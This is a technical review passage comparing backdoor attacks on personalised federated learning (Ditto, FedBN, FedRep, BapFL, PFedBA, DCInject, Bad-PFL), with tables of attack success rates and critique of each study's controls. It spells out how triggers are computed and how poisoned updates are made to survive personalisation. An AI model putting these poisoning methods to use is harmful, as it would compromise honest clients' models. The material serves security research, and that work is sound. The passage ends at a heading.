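In Ditto, the distance penalty is the only link between the personalised model and the global one. Fan and colleagues measured how much of a backdoor passes through it from the global model to the personalised one, using CIFAR-10, a ten-layer network and two attacks that change how the compromised client trains.

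Neurotoxin, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2022, restricts the attacker's changes mainly to parameters that ordinary training hardly alters. If three parameters typically change by 0.5, 0.2 and 0.01 in a round, the attacker changes the third, because honest updates are least likely to overwrite it. Fan and colleagues let Neurotoxin change the 10% of parameters with the smallest updates. PGD-Bkd, from *Attack of the Tails*, limits the total distance between the poisoned model and the global model so that the size of the update does not stand out. Fan and colleagues set this limit to 1.

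They then measured the ASR with the usual penalty, with no penalty, and with a penalty weighted more heavily on the parameters that matter most to the backdoor. They identified those parameters from the global model's gradients on triggered images. The figures are averages over FedProx, Ditto and pFedMe.

| Penalty | Neurotoxin, global model | Neurotoxin, personalised models | PGD-Bkd, global model | PGD-Bkd, personalised models |
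|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 93.1% | 72.7% | 93.0% | 75.7% |
| None | 92.7% | 11.7% | 91.9% | 10.9% |
| Weighted | 93.1% | 90.9% | 92.5% | 90.0% |

The personalised models' attack success rate (ASR) is about four fifths of the global model's with the usual penalty and almost zero without it. This drop is expected if the personalised model is a separate model that never receives the global parameters, so the result without a penalty mainly confirms that the backdoor reaches personalised models through the penalty.

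The result for FedProx is odd, however. Without its penalty, FedProx is the same as FedAvg, and a client's copy starts each round from the backdoored global model. Yet Neurotoxin's ASR on the personalised models was only 14.0%. In Fan and colleagues' algorithm, each client trains its copy of the global model first and a personalised model afterwards, whatever the method. Their personalised FedProx model may therefore be a separate model that the client keeps between rounds, as in Ditto. If so, the three methods were more alike in this experiment than in the papers that introduced them.

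A short calculation shows why even a weak penalty can transfer a backdoor. Consider a parameter that affects only triggered images, so that clean data do not change it. With a learning rate of $\eta$, each training step moves the personalised value towards the global one by

$$\eta\lambda\,(\theta_g - \theta_i)$$

Fan and colleagues set both $\eta$ and $\lambda$ to 0.1, so each step closes 1% of the remaining gap, and the 15 steps in a round close 14%. A client takes part in about 100 of the 1,000 rounds. If the global value stays the same, those 1,500 steps close nearly all of the gap, and would still close 78% with $\lambda=0.01$. Qin and colleagues similarly found that lowering Ditto's $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.01 reduced Blended's ASR only slightly. It also made training converge much more slowly, so a weaker penalty was a poor defence.

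If all the backdoor's parameters were like this, the personalised models would have about the same ASR as the global model. Their ASR is about 20 points lower, probably because many of the backdoor's parameters also affect clean images, and training on the client's own data changes those parameters. In the earlier Ditto example, $\lambda=0.1$ left the personalised value at 2.09 when the global value was 3. Raising $\lambda$ to 10 for that parameter would bring it to 2.91.

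The weighted penalty does something similar for the backdoor's most important parameters, and the ASR rises to about 90%. But Fan and colleagues do not report clean accuracy for this experiment or say whether the weighting made the penalty stronger overall. A stronger penalty on all parameters might have had much the same effect. An attacker could not use the method anyway, because it changes how honest clients train.

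### Training the private parameters on the trigger

For FedBN and FedRep, Fan and colleagues tested more directly whether the shared parameters carry a backdoor that the private ones do not use. After federated training under attack, they froze the shared parameters and trained only the private ones for 15 steps on a mixture of clean and triggered images. This training too would require control of honest clients' devices, so it is a diagnostic rather than a practical attack.

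| Attack and method | ASR before tuning | ASR after tuning on triggered images | ASR in the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurotoxin, FedBN | 59.5% | 96.9% | 10.7% |
| Neurotoxin, FedRep | 28.4% | 98.7% | 10.5% |
| PGD-Bkd, FedBN | 54.8% | 98.0% | 10.1% |
| PGD-Bkd, FedRep | 20.3% | 96.0% | 11.1% |

The rise has two possible explanations. The shared parameters may already respond to the trigger, in which case the private ones only have to connect that response to the target class. Alternatively, 15 tuning steps on triggered images may be enough to plant a new backdoor in any model. A proper control would repeat the tuning on models that had never been attacked. If their ASR stayed near 10%, the second explanation would be wrong.

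Fan and colleagues describe their control in two ways. In the main text, they train models without an attack and then tune them "similarly" to the others, which implies that the tuning included triggered images. In the appendix, they write that the control trains the model "solely on clean data". If this includes the tuning, the control models never saw a triggered image, and either explanation would lead to an ASR of about 10%. But the appendix may mean only that the federated training was clean, in which case the two descriptions agree.

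A control with triggered images could plausibly end near 10%. If a clean extractor gives the same output with and without the trigger, the classifier cannot distinguish the two versions of an image. When the tuning puts a weight of 0.8 on the correct class and 0.2 on the target class, as in the rest of Fan and colleagues' experiments, the classifier learns to give them probabilities of about 0.8 and 0.2, so it still predicts the correct class.

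But a classifier can learn part of a backdoor even when the extractor is clean, because the extractor can still respond to a trigger it was not trained on. Perifanis and Pavlidis trained an extractor centrally on clean sketches and froze it, and ten clients then trained only the classifier with FedAvg. After 50 rounds, a pixel trigger had an attack success rate (ASR) of 21.9% when 30% of the clients were malicious, 31.3% when half were, and 54.7% when all were. A defence reduced the ASR to 1.8%, so the ASR without a backdoor must be well below 10%, and even 21.9% is a real effect.

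This makes the wording of Fan and colleagues' control important but doesn't overturn their conclusion. Even with every client malicious, the sketch classifier reached only 54.7% over a clean extractor, whereas Fan and colleagues reached 96% to 99% in 15 steps over extractors that had been under attack. The comparison is rough because the networks, triggers and images differ, but it suggests that the shared parameters already contained most of what the backdoor required.

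### When private parameters protect less

Before any tuning, Neurotoxin's ASR against FedBN in the table is 59.5%, far above the 20% that Qin and colleagues found for their triggers on ResNet-18. Network size does not explain the difference, because Neurotoxin's ASR against FedBN was 60.6% when Fan and colleagues switched to ResNet-18.

The number of attackers probably matters more. When Fan and colleagues cut their compromised clients from ten to one, which took part about as often as the attacker in Qin and colleagues' experiments, the ASR against FedBN fell by nearly 50 points, roughly in line with Qin and colleagues' result. FedBN seems to stop an attacker who takes part occasionally but to be much less effective against one who takes part in most rounds.

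FedRep's protection also depends on the clients' data. With ten compromised clients, Neurotoxin's ASR against FedRep was 28.4% on non-IID data and 95.3% on IID data. With one compromised client, it was still 75.3% on IID data. If the extractor represented the patch only as a separate number, as in the invented example, private classifiers should have ignored it on both kinds of data.

Patch backdoors may fail to reach personalised models because honest clients' classifiers differ from the attacker's. The attacker trains the extractor to give patched images the features that its own classifier associates with the target class. With IID data, honest clients' classifiers are likely to resemble the attacker's, so they also assign patched images to the target class. With non-IID data, the classifiers differ, so fewer make that mistake. Fan and colleagues offer another explanation: honest updates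 erase the backdoor from the shared parameters faster when the data are non-IID. The two effects could occur together, and the IID figures are not enough to tell them apart.

Qin and colleagues, by contrast, found that partial model-sharing also protected better than full sharing on IID data. The results may differ because their attacker could only change images and labels, while Neurotoxin requires control over training.

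*Lurking in the shadows*, which introduced another attack on personalised models, likewise says that personalisation can dilute a backdoor but may give a false sense of security. *DCInject* (2026) also acknowledges that local training can weaken pixel triggers, but proposes a frequency-based trigger meant to survive personalisation.

### Why the two studies differ on Ditto

Qin and colleagues conclude that Ditto gives no real protection, while Fan and colleagues conclude that Ditto's penalty is too weak to transfer the backdoor fully. Both groups used CIFAR-10, 100 clients, a Dirichlet concentration of 0.5 and $\lambda=0.1$, but reported different figures.

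| Study and network | Trigger or attack | ASR under FedAvg | ASR under Ditto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues, ResNet-18 | Patch | 89.2% | 85.1% |
| Qin and colleagues, ResNet-18 | Blended | 97.5% | 95.6% |
| Qin and colleagues, small network | Patch | 76.5% | 71.2% |
| Qin and colleagues, small network | Blended | 76.7% | 76.8% |
| Fan and colleagues, ResNet10 | Neurotoxin | 80.5% | 69.0% |
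| Fan and colleagues, ResNet10 | DBA | 92.4% | 76.5% |
| Fan and colleagues, ResNet10 | FCBA | 97.3% | 79.2% |

The size of the network may not explain the difference, even though Qin and colleagues' small network has Ditto figures close to those for ResNet10. On the small network, the backdoor was already weak under FedAvg, and Ditto lowered the ASR by five points at most. In Fan and colleagues' experiments, Ditto lowered it by between 11 and 18 points for the three attacks in the table.

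Attacker strength does not explain it either. Fan and colleagues used the stronger attacker, which should have raised the attack success rate on the personalised models.

The penalty may also differ. Ditto's original penalty uses the squared distance between the two models, whereas Qin and colleagues write it with the unsquared distance. If their code does the same, $\lambda=0.1$ does not have the same strength in the two studies. Qin and colleagues' clients also trained for two passes over their data in each round, compared with about one in Fan and colleagues' experiments. By the earlier calculation, the extra pass should matter little for parameters that training on clean data does not change, but it may matter for the others.

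There is also some doubt about how much Ditto lowered the ASR in Fan and colleagues' experiments. Ditto trains its global model the same way as FedAvg, so Neurotoxin should work about equally well against both. Yet Fan and colleagues report an ASR of 95.0% for Ditto's global model and 80.5% for FedAvg. The FedAvg figure may come from clients' copies after some further local training, since the paper generally reports results for clients' own models. The ASR for Ditto's personalised models is 69.0%, which is 26 points below the figure for its global model but only 11.5 points below the FedAvg figure.

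Neither study varies the network, the penalty and the amount of local training separately, so the cause of their disagreement is unknown. They disagree more about how much personalisation weakens the backdoor than about whether clients are in danger. Even at Fan and colleagues' lowest figure for Ditto, adding the trigger to an image produces the target class about seven times in ten.

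## Can artificial triggers be designed to survive personalisation?

Most of the attacks in these comparisons were designed for federated learning with a single global model. Three other attacks also use artificial triggers but were designed for personalised models. BapFL changes how the compromised client trains, PFedBA chooses the colours of the patch, and DCInject replaces the patch with a change to the image's frequencies. If these three work where ordinary patches fail, a trigger's absence from clean data is not enough to explain the failures.

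### Keeping the patch away from the classifier

*BapFL* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) attacks FedPer, in which clients train the extractor and classifier together, instead of in turn as in FedRep. Ye and colleagues think ordinary patches fail because the attacker's classifier differs from the honest ones, and they see two causes for this difference. One is that clients hold different data. The other is the poisoning, because a classifier trained to label patched cars "bird" moves away from classifiers trained without patches.

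BapFL addresses the second cause by never training the classifier on the trigger. In each step, the compromised client trains the whole model on clean images, then holds the classifier fixed and trains only the extractor on patched ones. In the earlier three-number example, the attack relied on a weight for the patch number $z$ that honest classifiers did not have. Under BapFL that weight stays at zero, so the extractor can get a patched car labelled "bird" only by raising the bird number $b$ or lowering the car number $c$, which honest classifiers also use.

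They do not all weigh them in the same way, though, because their data differ. BapFL therefore adds random noise to the compromised client's classifier, as a stand-in for the classifiers that the attacker cannot see. With $\omega$ for the extractor's parameters, $\psi_a$ for those of the attacker's classifier and $\tilde L_a$ for the loss on patched images, the objective is

$$\min_{\omega}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tilde L_a(\omega,\;\psi_a+\epsilon_i), \qquad \epsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma)$$

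Each noisy classifier $\psi_a+\epsilon_i$ imitates that of one of the $N$ clients, and $\sigma$ sets how far the imitations stray from the original.

Suppose training without noise stops when a patched car has $b=2.2$ and $c=2$. The attacker's classifier labels it "bird". An honest client with few birds in its data might multiply $b$ by 0.8, which gives 1.76, so its classifier still labels the image "car". If noise varies the attacker's own multiplier between 0.7 and 1.3, the extractor must raise $b$ to about 2.9 before the attack works every time. At $b=3$, the honest client's bird score is 2.4, so its classifier also labels the car "bird".

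Ye and colleagues tested the attack on handwritten digits (MNIST), pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and CIFAR-10, using a small grid pattern as the trigger. Values in the scaling column are approximate for the last two datasets. The first three columns of figures use a Dirichlet concentration of 0.5.

| Dataset | Scaled updates | BapFL without noise | BapFL | BapFL, concentration 0.1 | BapFL, concentration 3 |
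|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 37.2% | 78.5% | 94.2% | 46.8% | 100.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 39% | 71.5% | 80.9% | 35.6% | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 23% | 49.3% | 58.9% | 18.3% | 68.3% |

Scaling was the most effective of the three attacks compared with BapFL. Ordinary data poisoning had an attack success rate of only 14.4% on MNIST. Most of BapFL's advantage came from keeping the patch away from the classifier, and the noise added another 9 to 16 percentage points.

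Ye and colleagues tested the mechanism more directly on MNIST by applying Simple-Tuning, Qin and colleagues' defence, which resets and retrains the classifier. A backdoor that depends on a particular classifier should not survive this. The ASR of scaled updates fell from 37.2% to 17.9%, but BapFL's fell only from 94.2% to 88.7%. The new classifiers were trained without the attacker's involvement and still put most patched images in the target class, so the extractor must have been giving those images the target class's features.

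The results on non-IID data are much weaker. At a concentration of 0.1, where many clients have few or no images of some classes, BapFL's ASR on CIFAR-10 was 18.3%. This is probably still a real effect, because Ye and colleagues seem to have left target-class images out of the test, which lowers the ASR expected from a failed attack to well below 10%. The evidence for this is that one defence reduced the ordinary attacks to below 0.5% on MNIST. But BapFL is far from reliable in these conditions, which are the ones where clients have most reason to personalise.

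The attacker also supplied an unusually large share of the updates in the BapFL experiments, two fifths compared with about a tenth in Fan and colleagues' experiments. The server used five of the 50 clients per round, and these always included both compromised clients once the attack began. With a single compromised client, which supplied a fifth of the updates, the ASR was still 89.7% on MNIST and 53.5% on CIFAR-10. BapFL remained effective when the attackers took part only every eighth round but lost much of its effect when they took part every sixteenth. Combining it with scaled updates brought the ASR at the sixteen-round interval back up to 83.6% on MNIST and 46.3% on CIFAR-10.

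Attack success also depends on how much of the network stays private. The CIFAR-10 network had eleven layers, and clients shared only the first six, so they kept five private, many more than just a final classifier. When they shared seven, the other attacks' ASR was more than 40 points higher, while clean accuracy rose by only about one point. An attacker this active could backdoor a network with four private layers using an ordinary patch, without designing a special trigger.

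Ye and colleagues also tested six defences on MNIST. Only Multi-Krum, a server rule that keeps the updates closest to one another, reduced BapFL's ASR to below 40%, bringing it down to 9.2%. Limiting how far the poisoned training could move the parameters raised the ASR to 70.6%.

### Choosing the colours of the patch

PFedBA, the attack in *Lurking in the shadows*, starts from the trigger instead. The attacker fixes the patch's place and size, then computes its colours from the current model and the compromised clients' data. A mask $m$ has the value 1 where the patch goes and 0 elsewhere, and $\Delta$ holds the colours. The triggered image is

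$$E(x,\Delta) = x\odot(1-m) + \Delta\odot m$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. On CIFAR-10, the patch is a square of eight by eight pixels in the middle of the image, so it covers 6% of the picture and usually part of the object.

The attacker chooses $\Delta$ in two ways. In loss alignment, it holds the model fixed and looks for the colours that make the model's loss for the target class as small as possible. A model that already tends to put the patch in the target class needs little further training to do so reliably. In gradient alignment, the attacker looks for colours that make the backdoor's gradient resemble the gradient of the ordinary task:

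$$\min_{\Delta}\; \sum_{(x,y)} \big\lVert \nabla_\theta L(E(x,\Delta),y_t) - \nabla_\theta L(x,y) \big\rVert_2$$

PFedBA uses loss alignment followed by gradient alignment in the first round of the attack, and gradient alignment alone after that.

The reason for matching gradients is that honest clients follow the ordinary task's gradient when they personalise. Let $g_c$ be that gradient, $g_b$ the backdoor's and $\eta$ the learning rate. A small step of clean training changes the backdoor's loss by approximately

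$$-\eta\; g_b \cdot g_c$$

For example, a model might have two parameters, with $g_c=(0.3,\,0.4)$ and $\eta=0.1$. If $g_b=g_c$, the step lowers the backdoor's loss by 0.025, so the honest client unknowingly strengthens the backdoor. If $g_b=(0.4,\,-0.3)$, the two gradients are at right angles and the step doesn't change the backdoor's loss. If $g_b=-g_c$, the loss rises by 0.025 and the backdoor gets weaker.

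Gradient alignment and loss alignment become hard to distinguish late in training. When a model fits its clean images well, their gradient is close to zero, so the best match is a patch whose gradient is also close to zero. Such a patch usually already makes the model predict the target class, which is also what loss alignment optimises for.

The researchers tested PFedBA on ten personalisation methods and four datasets, with ten of 100 clients compromised and ten clients taking part in each round. They also tested it against six defences. Without defences, its ASR was above 80% for every method and dataset. The table gives some of the CIFAR-10 results, along with results for two weaker ways of choosing a patch, a fixed patch and CerP. The fixed patch comes from their Sybil attack, in which compromised clients simply train on poisoned data. CerP is an older attack that adjusts a given patch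 but allows only slight changes.

| Method | Fixed patch | CerP | PFedBA without gradient alignment | PFedBA without loss alignment | PFedBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 43.7% | 64.3% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 98.7% |
| Ditto | 60.2% | 71.6% | 95.9% | 94.9% | 99.7% |
| pFedMe | 83.2% | 85.9% | 81.4% | 77.6% | 99.4% |
| FedRep | 59.8% | 73.7% | 95.5% | 94.8% | 99.4% |
| Per-FedAvg (HF) | 51.1% | 58.5% | 70.0% | 15.3% | 83.7% |

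Per-FedAvg trains the global model to be a good starting point for fine-tuning, and HF is one of its two versions.

In every row, the ASR rises from the fixed patch to CerP to PFedBA, as the attacker gets more freedom to choose the colours. *Lurking in the shadows* concludes that both kinds of alignment are necessary. This is true for Per-FedAvg (HF), where the attack barely worked without loss alignment, and for some of the experiments with defences. It is an overstatement for FedRep, where either kind alone brought the ASR to about 95%. On Fashion-MNIST under FedRep, the attack without loss alignment did slightly better than the full attack (95.7% against 93.3%). Most of the improvement over a fixed patch seems to come from computing the patch at all.

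Poisoned training also changes the model less under PFedBA than with the fixed patch. On Fashion-MNIST with fine-tuning, a compromised client's model ended up at a distance of 0.51 from the previous global model under PFedBA, compared with 1.06 with the fixed patch. This fits the idea behind loss alignment, that a well-chosen patch leaves less for the model to learn.

It is also unclear how much of the effect depends on the backdoor. If the colours alone made an unpoisoned model choose the target class, the trigger would be an adversarial perturbation confined to a square. The tables include an ASR for models trained without an attack (6.6% for fine-tuning on CIFAR-10), but it is not clear which patch was used. It was probably an ordinary patch, in which case the figure doesn't show how a clean model would respond to the computed one.

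### Changing the image's frequencies

*DCInject* alters an image's frequency components instead of adding a patch. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, from slow changes in brightness across the whole picture to fine detail. The zero-frequency component, called DC after direct current, represents the average brightness. If pixels run from 0 to 1 and average 0.5, removing a tenth of the DC component darkens every pixel by 0.05. The attack removes part of this component and adds random noise in the frequency domain. The adaptive version uses masks and weights to concentrate the noise where people are less likely to notice it.

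With $\mathcal F(u,v)$ for the image's component at frequency $(u,v)$, the trigger is

$$\mathcal F^*(u,v) = \mathcal F(u,v) - \delta\,\mu\,\mathbf 1_{(u,v)\in\mathcal L} + N(u,v)$$

Here $\mu$ is an average over the image's spectrum, $\delta$ is the strength of the change, $N$ is the noise and $\mathcal L$ is a band of low frequencies. The equation subtracts the same amount from every component in that band, not only from the DC component. The paper's pseudocode differs again by subtracting one number from all frequencies. A constant across all frequencies corresponds to a single bright point in the image, so this step would change one corner pixel and barely change the average brightness. It is unclear which version the researchers ran.

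The argument for persistence is that a patch is local, so a client's own training can disrupt it, whereas global statistics such as average brightness survive personalisation. But dark and bright photographs occur in every client's clean data with correct labels. Clean training should therefore work against a trigger that only changed brightness, as it does against a semantic trigger, but this trigger also includes noise that clean images lack.

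The experiments covered every combination of the frequency mask, perceptual weights and texture scaling. The attack success rate on CIFAR-10 stayed between 92.6% and 94.9%, and was 92.9% with none of the three and 93.9% with all of them. The researchers did not report a version without the DC change, so there is no direct evidence that this change contributes anything.

The main results are for FedBN with a ten-layer network. BadNet is the plain patch attack.

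| Dataset | DCInject, frequency version | DCInject, adaptive version | Bad-PFL | BadNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.5% | 96.8% | 91.6% | 94.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 94.3% | 96.8% | 98.2% | 92.2% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.2% | 94.8% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 99.5% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 97.8% |

On CIFAR-10, the adaptive version beat the plain patch by two points, and the frequency version did worse than the patch. Bad-PFL beat the attack on CIFAR-100, and the attack's leads elsewhere are mostly small, although *DCInject* describes it as consistently better than its competitors. The leads are also hard to tell from chance, since the standard deviations in the CIFAR-10 row range from 2.4 to 8.5 points. The frequency version scored 93.5% on CIFAR-10 in the main comparison and 94.3% with the same concentration in a test of data heterogeneity.

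DCInject's advantage is much larger against I-BAU, a removal method that looks for input changes a model is overly sensitive to and trains the model to ignore them. The researchers applied I-BAU to CIFAR-10 models for 20 rounds.

| Network and attack | ASR before I-BAU | ASR after I-BAU |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, DCInject adaptive | 98.2% | 90.3% |
| VGG-16, BadNet | 98.2% | 58.6% |
| ResNet-10, DCInject frequency | 97.3% | 88.8% |
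| ResNet-10, DCInject adaptive | 99.1% | 66.4% |
| ResNet-10, BadNet | 98.1% | 9.5% |

On VGG-16, the frequency version kept 75.1%, well below the adaptive version, but on ResNet-10 it did better than the adaptive version. Both versions beat the patch by at least 16 points on both networks.

This is good evidence that the frequency trigger is harder to remove, but weaker evidence about personalisation. The researchers say they used the set-up from the paper that introduced I-BAU. The plain patch also started from 98.1% on ResNet-10 here, compared with 94.9% in the FedBN experiment. The models they tried to clean may therefore not have been FedBN clients' personalised models.

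### A plain patch at 95% under FedBN

The BadNet column is harder to explain than the DCInject columns. A plain patch, with no adaptation to personalisation, reached 94.9% under FedBN on CIFAR-10, while the six attacks that Fan and colleagues compared with Bad-PFL reached between 27.5% and 59.5% in what looks like nearly the same experiment.

| | Fan and colleagues | *DCInject* |
|---|---|---|
| Network | ResNet10 | ResNet-10 |
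| Clients | 100, of which 10 compromised | 100, of which 10 compromised |
| Clients per round | 10 | 10 |
| Dirichlet concentration | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Local training per round | 15 steps on batches of 32 | 15 steps on batches of 32 |
| Rounds | 1,000 | 400 |
| Poisoning rate | 0.2 | Not stated |
| Models scored | Clients' personalised models | Not stated |
| ASR of the patch attacks | 27.5% to 59.5% | 94.9% |
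| ASR of Bad-PFL | 82.2% | 91.6% |

Bad-PFL also did nine points better in the second study, so conditions there may have favoured attackers in general. But patches did at least 35 points better.

Part of it may come from the choice of attacks. Fan and colleagues did not test plain training on a whole patch under FedBN. Each of their six attacks adds a step, such as scaling the update, splitting the pattern or restricting which parameters change, and some of these steps could weaken the attack. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because DBA and FCBA put no restriction on the attacker's training and worked very well under plain averaging, but reached only 31.3% and 37.9% under FedBN.

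The number of rounds could matter more. With 400 rounds instead of 1,000, each client takes part about 40 times instead of 100, so its private layers have less time to diverge from the attacker's. Similarly, Ye and colleagues observed that the ordinary attacks became less successful under FedPer as training went on. Nobody has published the same comparison for FedBN.

The patch and the poisoning rate may also differ. *DCInject* does not describe the size or position of its BadNet patch, and a large patch should be easier to learn. Its "10% poisoning ratio" is the share of compromised clients, not the weight of triggered images in their training. Fan and colleagues found that the ASR rises with that weight.

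The choice of models to score could explain the gap only if the DCInject figure covered the compromised clients alone, in which case 95% would be no surprise. In an average over all clients, the compromised ones would make up a tenth and could add at most ten points. The figure is probably an average over many clients' personalised models, because the clean accuracy in the BadNet row has a standard deviation of nine points, which is large for repeated runs of one experiment but normal across clients with different data.

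Other studies do not settle the matter. In *Lurking in the shadows*, the fixed patch had an ASR of 43.7% under FedBN after 200 rounds, which would be evidence against the number of rounds as the explanation. But four of the six attacks have the same ASR and clean accuracy under FedBN as under fine-tuning, to one decimal place, and so do the models without an attack, so the FedBN column may not be a separate measurement. Ye and colleagues, by contrast, found that FedBN gave "negligible defense" against a plain grid patch. However, their attackers supplied two fifths of the updates, and their description of the networks mentions no batch-normalisation layers, without which FedBN is the same as FedAvg.

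Fan and colleagues' own results contain a similar surprise. PGD-Bkd, the attack that limits how far the poisoned model moves, had an ASR of 54.8% under FedBN. When the server also clipped large updates as a defence, the ASR rose to 94.3%. This is probably because clipping shortens honest clients' large updates but barely affects the attacker's, which are already short, so the attacker's share of the average grows. The result shows that a patch can reach an ASR of 94% under FedBN with this network and this number of attackers.

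The difference between the two studies is still unexplained. The obvious way to resolve it would be to repeat the DCInject experiment with a stated patch and poisoning rate, scoring it at several points in training. Until then, FedBN is a poor test of whether a trigger has adapted to personalisation. DCInject's 96.8% cannot show that its design overcomes an obstacle if an ordinary patch in the same experiment faced almost no obstacle. FedRep would have been a harder test, but *DCInject* reports personalised results only for FedBN.

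### Hypernetworks and frozen extractors

Attackers face a different problem when a hypernetwork does the personalisation, as in *How to Backdoor HyperNetwork in Personalized Federated Learning?* by Lai and colleagues. *Lurking in the shadows* points out that this task resembles backdooring ordinary federated learning, because one shared network generates all the clients' models and the clients do not adapt them afterwards. A successful attack therefore shows that a backdoor can pass through the shared network, but not whether a trigger survives a client's own clean training.

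Federated transfer learning often reverses FedRep's arrangement. In Perifanis and Pavlidis's sketch experiment, for example, the clients jointly trained a classifier over a frozen extractor. BapFL would not work here because it poisons only the extractor, which is frozen. An attacker could still compute a patch to suit the frozen extractor, as in loss alignment, but Perifanis and Pavlidis did not compute theirs this way.

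### "Artificial" or "not adapted to personalisation"?

The second description fits the failing triggers better than the first does. BapFL is the clearest evidence, because Ye and colleagues changed the training but kept the grid pattern. The pattern was no more common in clean data than before, yet its ASR on MNIST rose from 14.4% with ordinary poisoning to 94.2%. PFedBA's patch has the same position and size as the fixed patch and is also absent from clean images, but its ASR under FedRep was 99.4%, compared with 59.8% for the fixed patch.

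However, adaptation is neither necessary nor sufficient for an attack to succeed. Without it, the fixed patch had an ASR of 83.2% under pFedMe, and BadNet did very well under FedBN. BapFL does adapt, but reached only 18.3% on strongly non-IID images.

BapFL and PFedBA both survive personalisation by giving patched images features that honest classifiers already associate with the target class. BapFL trains the extractor to produce those features when it receives the patch, while PFedBA looks for a patch that produces them with as little training as possible. PFedBA's patch is therefore close to a natural-feature trigger, even though its pixels look like nothing in the clean data. The main difference from Bad-PFL is that PFedBA pastes the same square into every image, while Bad-PFL computes a separate faint change to the whole of each image.

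## How do triggers built from the target class's own features work?

Bad-PFL, the attack by Fan and colleagues, builds its whole trigger from features that the global model already associates with the target class, without the patch that PFedBA uses. If the target class is birds, for example, training on honest clients' pictures of birds should therefore preserve the backdoor.

### Two faint changes to each image

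The trigger for an image $x$ is the sum of two perturbations:

$$T(x) = \delta + \xi$$

The target component $\delta$ adds features of the target class, and the disruptive noise $\xi$ weakens the features of the image's true class. Without the noise, the model might still classify a car with some bird features as a car, because it still has wheels and windows. Each perturbation may change a colour value by at most 4/255 of the full range, which is four steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255, so together they can change it by at most eight steps.

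Fan and colleagues introduce the target component as a single pattern for all images:

$$\delta = \arg\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(F(x+\delta;\theta_g),\,y_t)\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon$$

Here $\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty$ is the largest change to any single value and $\epsilon$ is 4/255. The solution is the pattern that makes the global model most likely to predict the target class, averaged over the compromised clients' images. Those images can belong to any class because the objective replaces their labels with $y_t$, so the attacker needs no pictures of birds. The global model has learned from other clients what birds look like, and the attacker extracts that knowledge from the model's parameters.

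The attack uses a small network, the generator $G_w$, to produce a pattern suited to each image, because a single pattern for all images would work less well and be easier to detect. The pattern for image $x$ is $\delta = \epsilon\, G_w(x)$. The generator's outputs lie between −1 and 1, so no colour value changes by more than $\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is four steps, an output of 0.5 raises a colour value by two steps.

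The noise comes from the gradient of the loss for the correct label $y$:

$$\xi = \sigma\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(F(x;\theta_g),y)\big)$$

For each colour value, the sign of the gradient shows whether raising or lowering the value would make the model's answer worse. The noise moves every value by the full $\sigma$, also 4/255, in the direction that makes the answer worse. Gradients of 0.3, −0.1 and 0.002 therefore change their values by +4/255, −4/255 and +4/255.

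Such small steps have a large effect because there are so many of them. The loss rises by approximately $\sigma$ times the sum of the gradients' sizes. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so if the average gradient has a size of 0.05, the loss rises by about $\frac{4}{255}\times 3{,}072\times 0.05 \approx 2.4$, which would cut the model's confidence in the correct class from 90% to about 8%.

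### What a compromised client trains, and in what order

When the server picks a compromised client, the client downloads the global model as usual and also gets the latest generator from the attacker. It trains the generator first, for 30 steps, to minimise

$$\min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L\big(F(x+\epsilon\, G_w(x)+\sigma\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(F(x;\theta_g),y));\,\theta_g),\;y_t\big)\Big]$$

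This formula already includes the noise, so the generator learns a pattern that works in combination with the noise. The client then returns the generator to the attacker, who can pass it on to the next compromised client.

Next, the client trains its copy of the global model on the usual mixture of clean and triggered images. It then trains its own personalised model with whatever method the system uses, and uploads the poisoned copy of the global model to the server.

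The generator and the global model therefore adapt to each other over many rounds. The generator finds patterns that the model associates with birds, the poisoned training strengthens that association, and the next compromised client starts from the stronger association. This should make the attack more effective. It could also make the trigger less natural, because the poisoned training can lead the global model to classify images as birds based on patterns that no real bird has.

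Bad-PFL adds a modest amount of work to local training. In Fan and colleagues' timings under FedBN, a client's local training took 0.20 seconds without an attack, 0.61 seconds with Bad-PFL and 1.48 seconds with PFedBA. To use the trigger afterwards, the attacker needs the generator, a copy of the global model and the true class of the image, but not the victim's personalised model.

### Why honest clients' data teach the same link

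In the earlier three-number example, clean training never changed the classifier's weight for the patch number $z$, which was zero on every clean image. The bird number $b$ is different. Suppose the classifier multiplies it by a weight $v$, so that the bird score is $vb$. The gradient for that weight is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v} = \operatorname{mean}\big[(p-t)\,b\big]$$

where $p$ is again the probability of "bird", and $t$ is 1 for birds and 0 otherwise. Take a bird with $b=2$ and $p=0.7$, and a car with $b=0.5$ and $p=0.2$. The bird contributes −0.6 and the car 0.1, so the mean is −0.25. With a learning rate of 0.1, one training step raises $v$ from 1 to 1.025. The honest client has made its classifier slightly more responsive to bird features, simply to recognise birds better.

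Suppose the trigger raises a car's $b$ from 0.5 to 1.8 and lowers its car number $c$ from 2 to 1.2. Classifiers with $v=1$ and $v=0.8$ both label it "bird", the second with a bird score of 1.44. The attacker doesn't have to know which of these classifiers the victim has.

Fan and colleagues argue that triggers built from the target class's own features avoid the obstacles that stop patches. A Ditto client learns the link between those features and the class from its own data, so the backdoor does not depend on the distance penalty. A FedRep client's private classifier also learns the link from the client's data. Further training on clean data should leave the backdoor in place, which removal tests can check. But a model trained with no attacker would learn the same link, so the poisoned training may be unnecessary and this may not be a backdoor at all.

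If the model learns much of its response to the trigger from honest clients, the attack should need few compromised clients. With one compromised client in 100, Bad-PFL still had an ASR of 94.0%, apparently under FedRep. The proportion of compromised clients does matter, though. With 200 clients under FedRep, the ASR was 98.5% when 20 were compromised and 85.9% when ten were. Oddly, the ASR was lower with ten compromised clients in 200 than with one in 100, and Fan and colleagues do not comment on this.

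### How Bad-PFL compares with patch attacks

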